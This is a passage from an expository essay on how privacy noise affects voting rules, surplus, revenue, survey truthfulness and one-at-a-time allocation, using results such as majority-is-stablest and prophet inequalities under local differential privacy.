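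The "majority is stablest" theorem concerns rules that build half the time. For any δ between 0 and 1/2, such a rule's noise sensitivity can fall below arccos(1 − 2δ)/π only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the largest individual influence does. A rule can spread influence thinly and still exceed this minimum. In the committee rule, each resident's influence is only 1.6%, yet noise at δ = 1/4 changes 45% of decisions.

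Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved the theorem in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2010). According to *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017), the conjecture behind it came unexpectedly from the study of how well fast algorithms can divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

The proof has two main steps. The first uses an invariance principle, which *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) describes as a nonlinear generalization of the central limit theorem. When no one has much influence, replacing each ±1 type in the rule's expansion with a normally distributed number hardly changes the rule's response to noise, so a question about lists of votes becomes one about regions of continuous space. The second step uses Christer Borell's 1985 result that, among all regions with a given probability,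 noise is least likely to move a random point across the boundary when the boundary is flat. A flat boundary corresponds to a threshold on a weighted sum, and simple majority is the case with equal weights and a threshold of zero.

The theorem is of little use for towns of ordinary size, because the tolerance in its original proof shrinks only like log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ), where τ is the cap on influence. For a majority vote among 10,001 people, that ratio is still about 0.33, as large as the noise sensitivity at δ = 1/4, and the tolerance is the ratio times an unspecified constant. For a particular rule in a particular town, it is better to calculate the noise sensitivity directly.

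*Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) proves that, among rules in which everyone has low influence, only those close to weighted majorities come near the minimum damage from noise. In October 2026, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* sharpened this result by showing that a rule's distance from a threshold rule grows only as the square root of its shortfall in stability.

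Some bodies give members unequal votes, for instance in proportion to their property. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proved that noise changes at most a share 2√δ of decisions under any weights and any threshold. At δ = 0.01 this limit is 20%, so no weighted vote can be as sensitive to noise as the odd-or-even rule. As δ approaches zero, a weighted vote in a large body is at most about 25% more sensitive than simple majority. Peres asked whether simple majority might be the most sensitive weighted vote. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists a conjecture of this kind, and *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (2022) cites a counterexample that Vishesh Jain found in 2017.

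### How much surplus the noise costs

When noise changes a decision, the town may lose a lot of surplus or almost none, so noise sensitivity alone does not measure lost efficiency. Pourbabaee and Echenique (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2025) use the same expansion to derive the expected surplus.

Let f = (1 + D)/2, so that f is 1 when the town builds and 0 when it doesn't. For majority of three,

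f = ½ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₃ − ¼x₁x₂x₃.

A library is worth (b + xᵢ)/2 to resident i, where b is the town's general leaning towards building. The town bases its decision on the noisy reports y, so the expected surplus is the average of the product of f(y) and the sum of the residents' values. This surplus splits into two parts.

The first part comes from b and equals bna₀/2, where n is the number of residents and a₀, the constant term of f, is the probability that the town builds. Noise does not change this probability, because noisy reports are as evenly divided between high and low as the types are.

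The second part comes from the types. Multiply xᵢ by each term of f(y) and average over all lists. Every product averages to zero except the one with the term in yᵢ alone, which noise has multiplied by 1 − 2δ. If aᵢ is the coefficient of that term, then

expected surplus = bna₀/2 + (1 − 2δ)(a₁ + … + aₙ)/2.

Terms of degree 2 and above affect how often decisions change, but they drop out of the surplus entirely.

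The coefficient aᵢ is half the amount by which resident i raises the chance of building when her type is high instead of low. In a majority of three, that chance is 75% if she is a high type and 25% if she is a low type, so aᵢ is 1/4. A rule is implementable if some set of transfers makes it incentive compatible and satisfies the participation constraint. Pourbabaee and Echenique prove that a rule is implementable exactly when none of the aᵢ is negative, so that a favourable report never makes building less likely on average. Their Proposition 4 follows. Under every implementable rule, surplus falls in a straight line as δ rises, and so does the most revenue the town can expect to raise. (Surplus stays level if all the aᵢ are zero, as under the odd-or-even rule.)

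When b = 0, the first part disappears and noise multiplies the whole surplus by 1 − 2δ. At δ = 1/4, surplus therefore halves under all three rules. It falls from 0.375 to 0.1875 under majority of three, from 0.25 to 0.125 when one resident decides, and from 2.8 to 1.4 under the committee rule, although noise changes far more of the committee rule's decisions. With the privacy parameter ε at 1, 46% of the surplus remains, and at ε = 0.1, 5% remains.

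When b = 0, noise therefore does not change how the rules rank by surplus. O'Donnell shows that, with an odd number of voters, majority has the largest possible sum of degree-1 coefficients, so it gives the highest surplus at every noise level. In a town of 10,001, majority yields about 20 units without noise and 10 at δ = 1/4. The rule that noise disturbs least, letting one resident decide, yields at most 0.25 units.

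### Close votes

Noise sensitivity rises steeply when noise is first added, but the loss of surplus does not. At δ = 0.01, noise changes 6.4% of decisions in a large majority vote but removes only 2% of the surplus. A coin toss would change half the decisions but lose all the surplus when b = 0, so doubling the first figure puts the two on the same scale. The comparison is then 12.8% against 2% at δ = 0.01, and 67% against 50% at δ = 1/4.

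The share of surplus lost differs from the share of decisions reversed because noise mostly reverses close votes, where little is at stake. With b = 0, a wrong decision reduces surplus by half the margin. The surplus formula then implies that the average margin in reversed votes, as a fraction of the average margin in all votes, is δ divided by the noise sensitivity. This fraction is 16% at δ = 0.01 and 75% at δ = 1/4, so heavy noise reverses many votes that were not especially close.

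Even then, the average loss per person is small. In a town of about 10,000 people, noise at δ = 1/4 reduces total surplus by about 10 units, or 0.001 per person. If a unit is $100, each resident gains or loses $50 from the library, and the noise costs an average of 10 cents per person. A resident hurt by a changed decision still loses the full $50, but nearly as many people gain $50 from the same change. The total loss grows only with the square root of the population, so the average loss is about $1 in a town of 100 and 1 cent in a city of a million.

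All these results depend on the assumption that types are like independent coin tosses. In a town of 10,000, the share of high types would then fall between 49% and 51% in 95% of votes, so nearly every vote would be close. Real opinion is often more lopsided. At δ = 1/4, noise reverses a majority vote 45% of the time if 50.1% of the town are high types, 12% if 51% are, 1% if 52% are, and practically never if 60% are. If opinions in a large town are usually lopsided, noise will change far fewer than a third of its decisions, and the few it does change will still be close votes.

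### Does noise sensitivity measure lost surplus after all?

Pourbabaee and Echenique argue that, in large populations, a rule's noise sensitivity determines how much noise distorts its surplus. They define surplus distortion as the average squared difference between the town's surplus with noise and its surplus without it. In Proposition 3, they state that as the population n grows, the distortion divided by n² approaches b²/4 times the noise sensitivity, uniformly over all rules. They conclude that, in a large economy, choosing a rule to minimize noise sensitivity is equivalent to choosing one to minimize surplus distortion.

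The proposition follows from the total value of the library, which is (bn + the margin)/2. With independent types, the margin is tiny compared with n, so the value is close to bn/2 whatever the list of types. Each changed decision therefore shifts surplus by about the same amount, so counting the changes works as well as adding up their squares.

When b = 0, both quantities in the proposition go to zero, so it holds but doesn't show how distortion and noise sensitivity are related. Dividing the distortion by n instead of n² makes the comparison possible, and the two no longer grow in proportion. Under majority rule with a large population, raising δ from 0.01 to 1/4 makes changed decisions about five times as common and the distortion about 115 times as large. A small positive b creates a similar problem unless the population is very large, because bn has to be much greater than the typical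 margin of √n. With 10,000 residents, b has to be well above 0.01.

When b is large enough for the proposition to be informative, another problem is that the squared difference counts gains as well as losses. Suppose a town of 1,001 with b = 1/2 decides by simple majority whether to build a library. The library is worth about 250 units to the town almost regardless of the types. At δ = 1/4, noise changes a third of decisions. In about half of these cases the town loses the library, and in the other half it gets one that the majority would have rejected. The square root of the distortion is about 144 units, but the average surplus falls by only about 3, from 131 to 128.

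Most of the inefficiency in this town comes from the simple majority rule itself, since always building would yield 250 units. Pourbabaee and Echenique acknowledge that, without a revenue target, always building gives the highest surplus in a large population and has zero noise sensitivity. Never building also has zero noise sensitivity and zero distortion, but it yields no surplus.

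## Do people still take part and tell the truth when their reports are noised?

The surplus figures in the previous section assume that all residents take part and report truthfully. A town that wants residents to help pay for the library has to use its payments to secure both. In Pourbabaee and Echenique's model, noise doesn't change the condition for truthfulness, but it makes participation more expensive, which reduces the town's revenue.

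In the examples below, b = 1 unless stated otherwise. The library is then worth one unit, or $100, to a high type and nothing to a low type, so it harms nobody. The town bills each resident based on the report it receives from her, which the noise may have reversed.

### Why honesty still pays

Suppose again that three residents decide by majority. The town builds with probability 75% if it receives a "high" report from a resident, and 25% if it receives a "low" one. To a high type, having the town receive "high" rather than "low" is therefore worth $50 before she pays for it. Let the extra charge c be the average bill after a "high" report minus the average bill after a "low" one. Without noise, a high type reports truthfully as long as c is at most $50.

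With noise, a high type who tells the truth instead of lying raises the chance that the town receives "high" by only 1 − 2δ. Her gain from honesty is

(1 − 2δ) × ($50 − c).

More noise shrinks this gain but can't make it negative, so the limit on c is still $50. A low type gains (1 − 2δ) × c from honesty, so c must not be negative, again whatever δ is. For other rules and other values of b, let F₊ and F₋ be the probabilities that the town builds after receiving "high" or "low" from a given resident. Pourbabaee and Echenique prove that a mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when, for every resident,

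(b − 1)/2 × (F₊ − F₋) ≤ c ≤ (b + 1)/2 × (F₊ − F₋).

Since δ does not appear, payments that make people truthful without noise also make them truthful with it.

Noise reduces the reward for honesty. In a majority vote among 10,001 residents, one report moves the chance of building by about 0.8 percentage points. Even if the town charges nothing, honesty is worth only 80 cents to a high type without noise and 40 cents at δ = 1/4. A resident who finds the form confusing may not bother for 40 cents. People sometimes misreport even when the rules give them no reason to. Pourbabaee and Echenique cite work by Hassidim and colleagues on applicants to graduate programmes, some of whom misstated their funding preferences even though the matching system rewarded honesty.

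δ drops out of the condition only because types in the model are like independent, fair coin tosses. F₊ and F₋ depend on the reports the town receives from the other residents, and randomly flipping fair coin tosses leaves them fair. If high and low types are not equally likely, noise changes F₊ and F₋. Suppose each of three residents is a high type with probability 90%, and the town builds only if all three reports are favourable. Without noise, a resident's "high" report leads to a library whenever the other two are high types, which has probability 81%, so she is willing to pay up to $81 extra. At δ = 1/4, each of the other reports arrives as "high" with probability 70%, so both do with probability 49%, and her limit falls to $49. If the extra charge were $60, this noise would therefore lead her to lie when she would otherwise have told the truth.

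The town can fix this by recalculating its charges for the new δ. Pourbabaee and Echenique write that other distributions of types require only some rescaling, but the flips still pull the share of "high" reports towards 50% after the values are rescaled. It also matters whether neighbours' types are independent. If neighbours tend to agree, a high type expects more favourable reports from others than a low type does, so the two types have different values of F₊ and F₋, and noise changes both.

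The timing of the noise also matters, because δ does enter the condition when the noise comes before the report instead of after it. Pourbabaee and Echenique consider a variant in which residents do not know their own types and act on a signal that is wrong with probability δ. With b = 1/2 and δ = 1/4, a resident whose signal is "high" expects the library to be worth $50 to her instead of $75, so a smaller charge for a favourable report is enough to make her lie.

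### Why participation costs more

In the example of three residents with b = 1, the town can charge $50 for a "high" report and nothing for a "low" one when there is no noise, so a low type loses nothing by taking part. If the town keeps these charges when δ = 1/4, a low type's report arrives as "high" a quarter of the time. She therefore expects to pay $12.50 for a library that is worth nothing to her, so she does not take part.

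The town has to lower both charges by $12.50 to bring her back. It now collects $37.50 after a "high" report and pays out $12.50 after a "low" one, so a low type breaks even on average. The town can't limit the discount to "low" reports, because high types would then claim it by reporting low.

| Three residents, majority rule | No noise | δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a "high" report arrives | $50 | $37.50 |
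| Payment after a "low" report arrives | $0 | −$12.50 |
| Expected gain of a low type | $0 | $0 |
| Expected gain of a high type | $25 | $37.50 |
| Expected revenue | $75 | $37.50 |
| Expected surplus | $112.50 | $93.75 |

The town loses $37.50 in revenue, but only half of this is lost surplus. The other $18.75 goes to the high types, who also get the discount that the town introduced for the low types.

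The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Revenue is the surplus minus whatever the residents keep. When the town charges as much as it can, low types keep nothing. A high type keeps what she could get by posing as a low type. She would then face the same chance of a library and the same expected bill as a low type, but the library would be worth one unit more to her. What she keeps is therefore equal to the chance of building after a resident sends "low", which is

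δF₊ + (1 − δ)F₋ = a₀ − (1 − 2δ)aᵢ.

As before, a₀ is the probability that the town builds, and aᵢ is half of F₊ − F₋ for resident i. Half of the residents are high types on average. Subtracting their expected share from the surplus formula in the previous section gives

maximum revenue = (1 − 2δ)(a₁ + … + aₙ) − n(1 − b)a₀/2.

Revenue therefore falls linearly as δ rises, and twice as fast as surplus does. Half of the lost revenue is lost surplus, and the other half always goes to high types.

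The last term is what the town pays residents to compensate for the library's harm to low types, and it disappears at b = 1. In the May 2024 version of Pourbabaee and Echenique's paper, the printed formula lacks the factor n in this term, but adding up the individual payments in the appendix produces it. With that factor, the last term grows in proportion to the population, while the first grows only with its square root. Suppose b is 0.99, so that the library costs each low type 50 cents. In a town of 10,000 that decides by majority, compensation is 25 units, or $2,500, while the first term is 20 units at δ = 1/4, so the town has to subsidise the mechanism. The paper's results about large populations and revenue, described below, can therefore be relied on at b = 1 but not for values noticeably below it.

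With noisy reports, the town can still implement every rule it could implement without noise, but fewer choices of payments will work. Pourbabaee and Echenique show that payments that get people to take part and tell the truth at one noise level also do so at every lower level, but not necessarily at a higher one.

This analysis treats participation as a bet that is fair on average. In the three-person example, a low type whose report flips pays $37.50 for something she doesn't want. The $12.50 she receives in other cases would make up for this over many repetitions, but the town builds the library only once. If residents dislike risking their own money, the town has to offer them more to take part than the model implies, and the extra cost grows with the size of the payment a flip can cause.

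### Which rule to use when the town needs money

At b = 1, only the first term of the revenue formula remains. The net vote is the number of favourable reports minus the number of unfavourable ones. The sum a₁ + … + aₙ equals the average net vote, counting as zero any list of reports for which the town does not build. Majority rule therefore raises the most revenue, because the town builds whenever the net vote is positive. In a town of 10,000, it raises about 40 units ($4,000) without noise and 20 at δ = 1/4.

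These sums are small for a library that is worth about $500,000 to the residents, because people can refuse to take part and a single report hardly affects whether they get a library. Revenue per resident is 40 cents in this town and would be 4 cents in a city of a million, even without noise.

If the town needs less money than majority rule would raise, it can use a different threshold. Pourbabaee and Echenique's Theorem 1 concerns a town that wants noise to change as few decisions as possible while still raising some revenue R. They prove that, in a large population, the town can do essentially no better than to move the threshold away from a zero net vote, and that it can move it up or down by the same amount. The two thresholds are +t√n and −t√n, where t solves

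φ(t) = R / ((1 − 2δ)√n)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, which peaks at 0.399 when t = 0.

The problem is not convex, so standard optimisation methods do not apply, and the proof instead works through the probability of building. Among rules that build with a given probability, the one that builds for the lists with the highest net votes raises the most money. This maximum revenue falls as the probability moves away from 50%, so a revenue target sets a lower and an upper limit on how often the town can build. Pourbabaee and Echenique then use a general form of the "majority is stablest" theorem to show that, among vote-counting rules that build with a given probability, a threshold rule is asymptotically the least sensitive to noise. A threshold rule also becomes less sensitive as the probability moves away from 50%. The best probabilities are therefore the two ends of the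 permitted range.

Suppose the town of 10,000 needs 15 units, or $1,500, and sets δ at 1/4. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.30 and t is about 0.75. The town can set the threshold for building at a net vote of −75, which is met 77% of the time, or at +75, which is met 23% of the time. Under either rule, noise changes about 24% of decisions, compared with 33% under majority rule, but the town gives up a quarter of the revenue it could have raised.

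Of the two tied thresholds, the lower one gives more surplus. In Theorem 2, Pourbabaee and Echenique find that for large n, the rule that gives the highest surplus while still raising R is the threshold rule at −t√n. This proof is simpler because surplus and revenue are both sums over the possible net votes, so the town can decide separately for each net vote whether to build. The town can multiply revenue by a weight and add it to surplus. Building at a higher net vote contributes more to both, so the town should build only above some cutoff. A higher weight on revenue moves the cutoff up towards zero, which raises more money but leaves the town without a library more often. The town should therefore choose the lowest weight that meets its revenue target.

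For a target of 15 units, the best rules are, to leading order:

| δ | ε | Lowest net vote at which the town builds | Chance of building | Decisions changed by noise | Surplus (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −140 | 92% | 0% | 4,600 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | −75 | 77% | 24% | 3,880 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | −35 | 64% | 34% | 3,200 |
| 0.312 | 0.79 | 0 | 50% | 38% | 2,510 |

No rule raises 15 units when δ is above about 0.312, so a town that insists on raising that much cannot offer its residents an ε below about 0.79.

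With a fixed revenue target, raising δ from 0 to 1/4 reduces surplus by about 720 units, or $7 per resident (see the surplus column). If the town always used majority rule, the same noise would reduce surplus by only about 10 units, or 10 cents per resident. Nearly all of the $7 loss comes from the change in the threshold. The town has to withhold the library more often, even though the library harms nobody, because people pay only if their reports affect the decision.

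The conflict depends on the revenue target. Without one, the town can always build, which requires no reports and so gives complete privacy. Always building is the best rule at b = 1 in a town of any size, but for smaller positive values of b it is close to the best rule only in a large town. Pourbabaee and Echenique explain in their Remark 7 that the per-resident surplus that depends on people's types shrinks with the square root of the population.

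A large town in this model therefore has little reason to ask residents anything unless it wants to charge them. This again depends on types being independent. With b = 1/2, building is inefficient only if fewer than a quarter of residents are high types. That practically never happens in a large town where types are independent coin tosses, but it could easily happen in a real town, and the reports would then be useful even if the town didn't charge anyone.

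### What survey respondents do

Residents in the model understand the noise and weigh it correctly. Most of the evidence on real people comes from surveys that use randomised response, where respondents usually pay nothing and no collective decision depends on their answers. But these surveys do test whether noise makes people more willing to answer and to tell the truth.

Few studies can check the answers against the facts. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro could do so in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* because they asked about a vote whose results were public. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll taken the day before had found only 44% of likely voters opposed. The researchers telephoned 2,655 people in 19 counties who were listed in official records as having voted.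 In those counties, 65% of votes were against the amendment, but when interviewers asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", and 19% refused to answer or said they didn't know.

The interviewers also asked 943 of these people to toss a coin in secret. Each was to say "yes" if the coin landed heads or they had voted "yes", and "no" otherwise. About 13% did not answer, fewer than with the direct question. Of those who did, 32% said "no". Since a "no" requires tails, doubling this figure gives an estimate of the share who voted "no". The estimate was 63%, close to the true share. Among people who answered the direct question with "yes" or "no", 40% said they had voted "no".

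This result supports randomised response, but it is poor evidence that people value the mathematical protection. The embarrassing answer in Mississippi was "no", and this one-coin procedure doesn't protect that answer because the coin can only force a "yes". The coin may have reassured people simply by making the question feel less like a demand for a confession.

Some respondents also ignored the instructions. In a practice round, interviewers used the same procedure to ask whether they had voted at all. Everyone in the sample had, so the right answer was "yes" whatever the coin showed, but about 8% said "no". When interviewers later asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that some people never tossed the coin. Allowing for this lowers their estimate of the "no" vote to about 55%, which is still closer to the truth than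 the direct answers.

Other experiments found that noise made answers worse. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which respondents worried that others would take an innocent answer for an admission. Someone who has done nothing wrong may not want to say "yes" even when the coin flip requires it. In several of the experiments, randomised response produced lower estimates of the sensitive behaviour than direct questions did, and some estimates were negative. For example, if the coin flip requires half of all respondents to say "yes" but only 40% do, the usual correction gives (0.40 − 0.50)/0.50, or −20%.

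The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers only presented it that way. This fits the Mississippi result, because the coin there forced people to give the acceptable answer. Changing the procedure to address respondents' fear of misinterpretation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Chuang, Dupas, Huillery and Seban (2019) devised simple tests of whether respondents follow instructions to add noise to their answers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these tests showed respondents often ignore the instructions and give the least sensitive answer instead. A World Bank blog post concludes that the 2019 findings add to the pessimism about these methods.

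### Who controls the noise

Refusals of this kind harm everyone else's privacy as well as the accuracy of the survey. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have something to hide and admit it, and half of the other 900 must say "yes" because of a coin flip. If everyone complies, there are 550 "yes" answers, and 18% of them are true admissions. If half of those 450 innocent people refuse, the share rises to 31%. If all of them refuse, every "yes" is an admission, and the people with something to hide will stop saying it.

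Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, show that randomised response is strategically equivalent to asking directly in a model where people fear retaliation for what they report. *Eliciting private information with noise*, however, analyses randomised response as a game and finds many equilibria, in some of which people tell the truth. In its laboratory experiment, randomised response increased truth-telling even when the truth made others think worse of the person telling it.

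Alternatively, the survey system can add the noise instead of the respondents. Boudreau and colleagues tried this in telephone surveys of 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. The surveys asked whether a worker's supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed her. For a randomly chosen group, the system always recorded a "yes" correctly but turned 20% of "no" answers into "yes". Interviewers explained this to the workers beforehand.

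| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with automatic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

The increases are in the answers workers intended to give, after correcting for the noise. Reports of physical and sexual harassment more than tripled.

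Boudreau and colleagues explain the effect through the risk of a leak. They estimate that 5.7% of workers in the groups with noise complain of physical harassment, so about 25% of records there show a complaint. Fewer than one in four of those records come from workers who complained, so a leaked one is weak evidence that a worker did. Staying silent also protects workers less, because the system may record a complaint anyway. The noise protects only workers who say "yes", since a recorded "no" is always genuine, but few workers would mind an observer knowing that they had not complained.

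The study shows that reporting rose, but it has to assume that the additional reports were true because there was no independent record of the harassment. The interviewers also told workers in this group that the system made it safe to report, and that assurance may have increased reporting more than the noise did. However, neither extra friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out questions about a worker's team significantly increased reporting.

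Workers were as likely to complete the survey with noise as without it, and no more likely to drop out before a follow-up call two weeks later. But they agreed to take part before they knew about the noise, so the study could not detect people who would have stayed away because of it. A flipped answer also cost them no money, whereas in the library model it leads to a larger bill.

That bill gives residents a strong reason to tamper with the noise if they control it. Pourbabaee and Echenique prove that residents will report truthfully to a device that flips reports at random, but they do not consider residents who can overrule the device. In the three-person example at δ = 1/4, a low type whose report comes out as "high" owes the town $37.50. If she ignores the device and submits "low", she receives $12.50, so she gains $50 by cheating. If all low types do this, only high types submit "high"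 reports, and the noise no longer hides the type of anyone who submits one.

The town therefore needs a device that residents can't override but trust to keep their true reports secret. Boudreau and colleagues think such trust is possible in a workplace, where an outside survey organisation can build a reputation over time. They suggest that randomised response may be better for a single large survey by an organisation respondents don't know, despite the cheating, because respondents can see for themselves that the noise is real.

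## How much is lost when one item must go to the person who values it most?

The town needs only a total to decide on a library, and flips in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose instead that it wants to give one market stall to the resident who values it most. The surplus is then the winner's value alone. If values are independent, the other residents' reports carry no information about hers, so the town has to judge her value from one noisy report. A larger pool of applicants is more likely to include someone with a very high value, but it also produces more reports that are high only because of noise.

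### Applicants who arrive one at a time

*Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (Azize, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for n people who arrive one at a time. The decision maker knows the distribution of each person's value but never sees the value. Each person sends a report that satisfies local privacy at ε. The decision maker then either gives that person the item and stops, or turns them away for good, as a firm might with job candidates. The decision maker designs the noise and the stopping rule, and wants the chosen person's true value to be as high as possible on average.

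Even without noise, the decision maker may give the item away too early or hold out too long. Researchers measure this loss by comparing the decision maker with an imaginary prophet, who knows all the values in advance and picks the largest. The survey *Recent developments in prophet inequalities* (2018) states the classic result from the 1970s that someone who knows only the distributions can expect at least half as much value as the prophet.

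No better guarantee is possible. Suppose the stall is worth exactly $100 to the first applicant, while the second values it at $10,000 with probability 1% and at nothing otherwise. Either choice gives the town an expected value of $100. The prophet gives the stall to the second applicant when she values it at $10,000 and to the first otherwise, for an expected value of $199.

### Why one noisy bit is enough

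A single yes-or-no answer from an applicant serves the town at least as well as a report of her value in dollars with noise added. The town can only accept her or move on, so it can relabel every message that would lead it to accept as "yes" and every other message as "no". The decisions stay the same, and relabelling can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Azize and colleagues prove that the best question is whether the applicant's value is at least w, where w is what the town can expect if it turns her away. The answer is flipped with the usual probability δ = 1/(1 + e^ε), and the town accepts the first "yes". Asking this question is worth

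w + (1 − δ) × E[max(X − w, 0)] − δ × E[max(w − X, 0)],

where X is her value and E denotes an average. The second term is the gain from correctly accepting people above the threshold, and the third is the loss from wrongly accepting people below it. If the loss outweighs the gain, the town should ignore her report and do whichever is better on average: accept her unheard or move on.

The town calculates the thresholds backwards, starting with the last applicant. Suppose there are two applicants, each equally likely to have any value between $0 and $100, and ε = ln 3, so δ = 1/4. If the town reaches the second applicant, it gives her the stall without asking, for an expected value of $50, so it should ask the first applicant whether her value is at least $50. A "yes" comes from someone above $50 three times out of four, so her expected value after a "yes" is ¾ × $75 + ¼ × $25 = $62.50. After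 a "no", the town moves on to the second applicant and expects $50. The two answers are equally likely, so the recipient's expected value is $56.25 overall, compared with $62.50 if the answers had no noise.

If a third applicant comes before these two, her threshold is $56.25, and the same calculation gives an average of $59.47. The town can calculate all the thresholds before anyone arrives. Azize and colleagues prove that adjusting the questions based on earlier answers would not help.

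### The worst case

Compared with the best stopping rule that sees true values, the best private rule always keeps at least

e^ε / (n − 1 + e^ε)

of the expected value, and Azize and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible. (The expression is also the chance that k-answer randomised response passes on a true answer, with n in place of k.) With ten applicants and ε = ln 3, it equals 3/12, or 25%.

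One example close to this minimum has nine applicants who each value the stall at $3,400 with probability 1% and at nothing otherwise, followed by a tenth who values it at $100. Without noise, the town accepts the first applicant who values the stall at $3,400, or the tenth if there is none, and gets $385 on average. With noise, a "yes" raises the probability that an applicant values the stall at $3,400 from 1% to only 1 in 34, because most applicants value it at nothing and a quarter of those also produce a "yes". Accepting an applicant who produces a "yes" is then worth $3,400/34 = $100 on average, the same as waiting for the tenth. The reports therefore don't help, and the town gets $100 on average, or 26% of the $385. As the high values become rarer and proportionally larger, the share approaches 25%.

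The town can always keep a quarter by using a simple scheme. It sets the same thresholds that it would use without noise. The first applicant's report is "yes" with probability 3/12 if she meets her threshold and 1/12 if she doesn't. For the second applicant the probabilities are 3/11 and 1/11, and so on up to 3/4 and 1/4 for the ninth. The tenth gets the stall if nobody before her has taken it. An applicant who would have won without noise still wins a quarter of the time. If she is first, her chance is 3/12. If she is second, the first applicant, who missed her threshold, must report "no", so her chance is 11/12 × 3/11 = 1/4. The same cancellation works for everyone after her. Azize and colleagues use this scheme with one fixed threshold for all applicants.

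To guarantee half the value with n applicants, the town needs e^ε = n − 1, which means a flip probability of 1/n. With ten applicants ε is ln 9, or about 2.2, and with 100 it is ln 99, or about 4.6. With 100 applicants, a reported "yes" therefore multiplies an observer's odds that the true answer is "yes" by 99, which is little protection. In the library vote with b = 0, by contrast, δ = 1/4 halves the surplus regardless of the number of residents.

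Applicants can also have different privacy parameters. The guaranteed share is then 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−ε) over everyone but the last), since the last applicant never has to report. With ten applicants, the guarantee is 50% if the first nine all report at ε = ln 9, and it falls to 35% if one of those nine insists on complete privacy (ε = 0).

The town's loss is larger when measured against the prophet, who sees true values and doesn't have to decide early. Azize and colleagues show that the worst-case share is between 12.5% and 21.4% for ten applicants at ε = ln 3, but they have not found the exact figure.

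### A more ordinary case

These ratios are for applicants chosen to make the noise as harmful as possible. The backward calculation gives much smaller losses when every value between $0 and $100 is equally likely.

| Applicants | No noise | ε = 3 | ε = ln 3 | Share kept at ε = ln 3 | Guaranteed share at ε = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62.50 | $61.31 | $56.25 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | $69.53 | $67.55 | $59.47 | 86% | 60% |
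| 10 | $86.11 | $79.75 | $63.33 | 74% | 25% |
| No limit | $100 | $81.76 | $63.40 | 63% | 0% |

The town would get $50 even if it ignored the reports and chose an applicant at random. With ten applicants, using their true values would add $36, but using noisy reports at ε = ln 3 adds only $13.

The share kept also depends on how much applicants differ. If values run from $90 to $100 instead, the town keeps 98% with ten applicants, because even a poor choice is nearly as good as the best one. When a few people value the item far more than everyone else, the share kept is closer to the worst case.

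At ε = ln 3, adding applicants soon stops helping. Without noise, the town could raise its threshold as the pool grew and wait for someone whose value is near $100. With noise, most "yes" answers to a high threshold are false. If the town asks whether an applicant's value is at least $90, three quarters of the "yes" answers come from people below $90, and the average value behind a "yes" is $57.50. That average is highest, at about $63.40, when the threshold is also about $63.40. For values spread evenly from $0 to $100, this maximum is $100/(1 + e^(−ε/2)), so raising it to $90 requires an ε of about 4.4.

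No message that satisfies local privacy at ε = ln 3 can raise an applicant's expected value above $63.40, and the other applicants' messages carry no information about her. The limit is therefore the same whether people arrive one at a time or any number of them bid in a sealed-bid auction. Reports in dollars with Laplace noise do worse, since even the highest reports raise the expected value only to about $59.

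### Would it help to hear everyone first?

Azize and colleagues also compare the town with a private prophet, who sees only noisy reports but can read all of them before choosing. The town is guaranteed a fraction (1 + e^−ε)/2 of this prophet's value, however many applicants there are. At ε = ln 3, this fraction is two thirds.

The worst case is again a first applicant whose value is certain to be $100, followed by a second with a 1% chance of a $10,000 value. The town has to decide about the first applicant before it hears from the second, so it expects $100. The private prophet hears from both before choosing and picks the second if she reports a high value. At ε = ln 3 this yields $149.50 on average, compared with $199 when the prophet saw true values.

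The guaranteed share rises towards 100% as ε falls, but only because the private prophet becomes less able to tell applicants apart. In the ordinary case, waiting for every report before choosing helps very little. With ten applicants and values spread evenly up to $100, the private prophet gets at most $63.40 on average, while the town gets $63.33 by deciding on the spot. Nearly all the loss comes from the noise, so waiting would not recover it.

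### Applicants who want the item

Azize and colleagues assume that everyone randomises as instructed, and their model has no payments. Without payments, every applicant who wanted the free stall would answer "yes", so the town would give it to whoever came first. The results therefore apply where people have no reason to cheat or can't. Azize and colleagues mention online advertising, where a user's device could add the noise before an advertiser decides whether to buy space on the user's screen.

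Without noise, a price prevents false claims. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, a threshold works like a posted price, since people buy when their value is at least that high. As in the library vote, a price can still make honesty optimal when reports are noisy, but the town has to compensate applicants with no use for a stall, since a flipped report could bill them for one. If the town asks the first of two applicants whether the stall is worth at least $50 to her, with δ = 1/4, it raises $12.50 from her on average, half of the $25 that an ordinary price of $50 would raise.

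The town also has to hold applicants to their reports when the noise has made them false. If an applicant could decline the stall after her "no" was flipped to "yes", her refusal would reveal that she valued it below $50.

The allocation needs no noise if people mind only what outsiders can infer from the published price. *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, by Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, looks for the truthful, surplus-maximizing auction whose published price reveals least about the winner, as measured by the mutual information between the price and the winner's willingness to pay. If bidders need only expect not to lose money before they know the result, the most private such auction makes the payments random. The item still goes to the person who values it most, so no surplus is lost, but the auctioneer has to know who that is.

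### A buyer and a seller

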